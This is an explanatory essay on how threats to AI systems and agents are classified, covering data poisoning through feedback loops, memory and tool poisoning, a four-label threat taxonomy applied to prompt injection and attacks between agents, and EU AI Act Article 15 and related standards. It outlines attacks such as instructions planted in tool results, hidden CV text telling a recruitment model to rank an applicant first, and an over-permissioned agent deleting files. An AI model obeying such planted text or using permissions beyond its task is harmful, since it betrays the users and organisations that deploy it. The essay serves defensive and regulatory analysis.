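Suppose the bank's app makes 10,000 recommendations a day, split equally between two funds, and customers click on one in ten. Each night, the software retrains on that day's clicks and then recommends each fund in proportion to its share of them. If s_t is Fund A's share of the recommendations on day t, and an attacker adds a fake clicks for Fund A, its share the next day is on average

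s_(t+1) = (1,000 × s_t + a) / (1,000 + a)

If s_t is 0.5 and the attacker adds 100 fake clicks, Fund A's share rises to 600/1,100, or about 54.5%. Even if the attacker then stops, Fund A gets about 545 of the next day's 1,000 genuine clicks because the app recommends it more often, so its share stays at about 54.5%. This is data poisoning, since the attacker changed the training data. But it takes effect the next day and the system's own outputs sustain it, much as an agent's records of its own actions can preserve a false memory.

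A chatbot with memory but no tools is not stateless, so it falls outside the paper's definition of a non-agentic system. It is not an agent under NIST's definition either, unless its software feeds the results of the model's outputs back to the model in a loop. An attacker can still poison its memory, but the chatbot can only repeat a false rule, not act on it. The attack works like a behaviour-centric threat but does the kind of damage a static model can do.

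The opposite case is an agent with tools but no memory. It starts each task with a clean prompt, but if it can write to a calendar or a customer's file, it may read its own note the next day, so the bank may have unintentionally given it a memory that can be poisoned.

A self-driving car can use a static classifier to interpret camera images, but the car's movement changes what the camera sees next, so the whole system works in a loop. An altered image that makes the car swerve is an ordinary adversarial example with a physical result. Vassilev and colleagues classify such attacks under predictive AI, which has no tool-calling language model. Gupta and colleagues leave robots and other physical systems out of their study, so their distinction does not have to account for this case.

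These systems are hard to place because the line divides whole systems by several capabilities at once. The bank would get clearer answers by asking whether each system stores what it reads, whether it can change anything outside itself and whether its outputs come back as inputs. Gupta and colleagues take a similar approach in their own rubric, which grades memory and tool use separately.

### Describing a threat by four labels

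Baek and colleagues classify threats to agents without forcing each one into a single group. They describe a threat as

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

The review maps 32 families of threats using four sets, each of which can contain several labels. S is the set of affected parts, such as memory or tools. B is the set of trust boundaries, the places where information or authority passes between parties that should not fully trust each other. P is the set of violated security properties. A is the set of architectures, or arrangements of agents, in which researchers have tested the threat.

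For AgentDojo's attack, in which a tool returns data containing planted instructions, the two methods give these results:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which of the two kinds of threat is it? | Behaviour-centric |
| Which parts does it affect? | Reasoning and planning; actions and tools |
| Which trust boundary does it cross? | Between agent and tool |
| Which properties does it violate? | Integrity of the goal; integrity of actions and authorisations |
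| In which architecture did researchers test it? | A single agent |

The four labels are more useful to an engineer. They show where the text enters and what it can affect, so she can restrict what the agent may do after reading a tool's result.

They also separate attacks that the simpler method would group together. In AiTM, another attack in the review, someone intercepts messages between agents and makes the agents change their answers to multiple-choice questions. This is also behaviour-centric, but the boundary is between agents, so a defence that checks only tool results would miss it. In MAMA, a study of leaks between agents, one agent extracts private details that only another agent had. The boundary is again between agents, but the violated property is confidentiality. The simpler method does not clearly classify MAMA's attack, because it exposes private data through the agents'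 behaviour.

The way agents are connected also matters. Agents connected in a chain were particularly vulnerable to AiTM, but chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked less information in MAMA. The studies measured different things, so a bank cannot use them to choose one arrangement as the safest against every threat.

This method has its own weaknesses. The labels don't record the order of events. If a false rule passes from a web page into an agent's memory and then into an email, the labels show which parts were affected but not the path the rule took. The architecture label describes what researchers have tested, so a missing label doesn't mean an arrangement is safe. Baek and colleagues also apply the method only to agents, though the first three questions work for static models too. When a money launderer poisons a supplier's training text, he affects the model's weights,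 crosses the boundary between the public web and the supplier's dataset, and violates the integrity of the answers.

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), by researchers at Intel, presents a method for tracing an attack from one part of a system to the next. The method identifies eight types of asset, including inputs, outputs, datasets and model parameters. Tool descriptions and tool results count as inputs, and an agent's requests for action count as outputs. A prompt injection and an altered photograph are therefore both attacks on an input, whether or not the system is an agent.

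They then trace what an attacker gains at each step. Someone who can rewrite a tool description can add to the model's input and so influence its output. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also note that control over a training dataset gives influence over the model. These steps together make up the attack in which a student agent learns from a deceived teacher. The planted text enters the teacher's input, changes its output, becomes part of the student's dataset and ends up influencing the student's weights. The attack begins as prompt injection and becomes data poisoning when the teacher's output enters the student's dataset. A bank that gave the two threats to separate teams might find that neither team was monitoring that step.

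### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The way lawmakers classify threats can affect which defences companies have to build. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, before agents were in wide use, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to resist unauthorised attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. It then lists five things that technical measures should address where appropriate:

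- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which it defines as tampering with pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The list in Article 15 mainly names attacks on data and models. It does not mention planted instructions, poisoned memories or the misuse of tools. Another paragraph of the article covers systems that keep learning after release, and requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs. This requirement would apply to the feedback loop in a recommender if the recommender counted as high-risk.

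The gap is smaller than it looks from the list, because the general requirement covers any attempt to alter a system by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Lawyers can also read the list broadly. Suppose a job applicant hides white text on the white background of a CV, telling the bank's recruitment model to rank him first. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) groups this trick with adversarial examples in its questions about compliance with Article 15. That seems reasonable, because the text is an input designed to make the model err. The list is harder to apply to a recruitment agent that deletes other applicants' files because somebody gave it too many permissions.

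*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues more broadly that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear limits when it goes into use and fairly stable risks afterwards, and that agents strain both assumptions. The paper also points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Article 15 might therefore not apply to the bank's compliance agent. The EU has delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

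European standards bodies are drafting a cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, to support this part of the Act, and published the draft for comment in May 2026. The table of contents in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, follows the Act's list. The five items take up about eleven pages, and each has subsections on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Threats to generative AI take up less than a page, and no heading mentions agents, tools or memory.

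The headings may understate what the draft covers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats privilege management as the most important part of the standard's scope for agents, and says that limits on privileges must be enforced outside the model. For example, if an agent only needs to read files, the developer should connect it to a service that cannot delete them, regardless of the system prompt.

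Another European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, does cover indirect prompt injection as well as data poisoning, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*. Indirect prompt injection matters especially to agents. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published the standard in January 2026.
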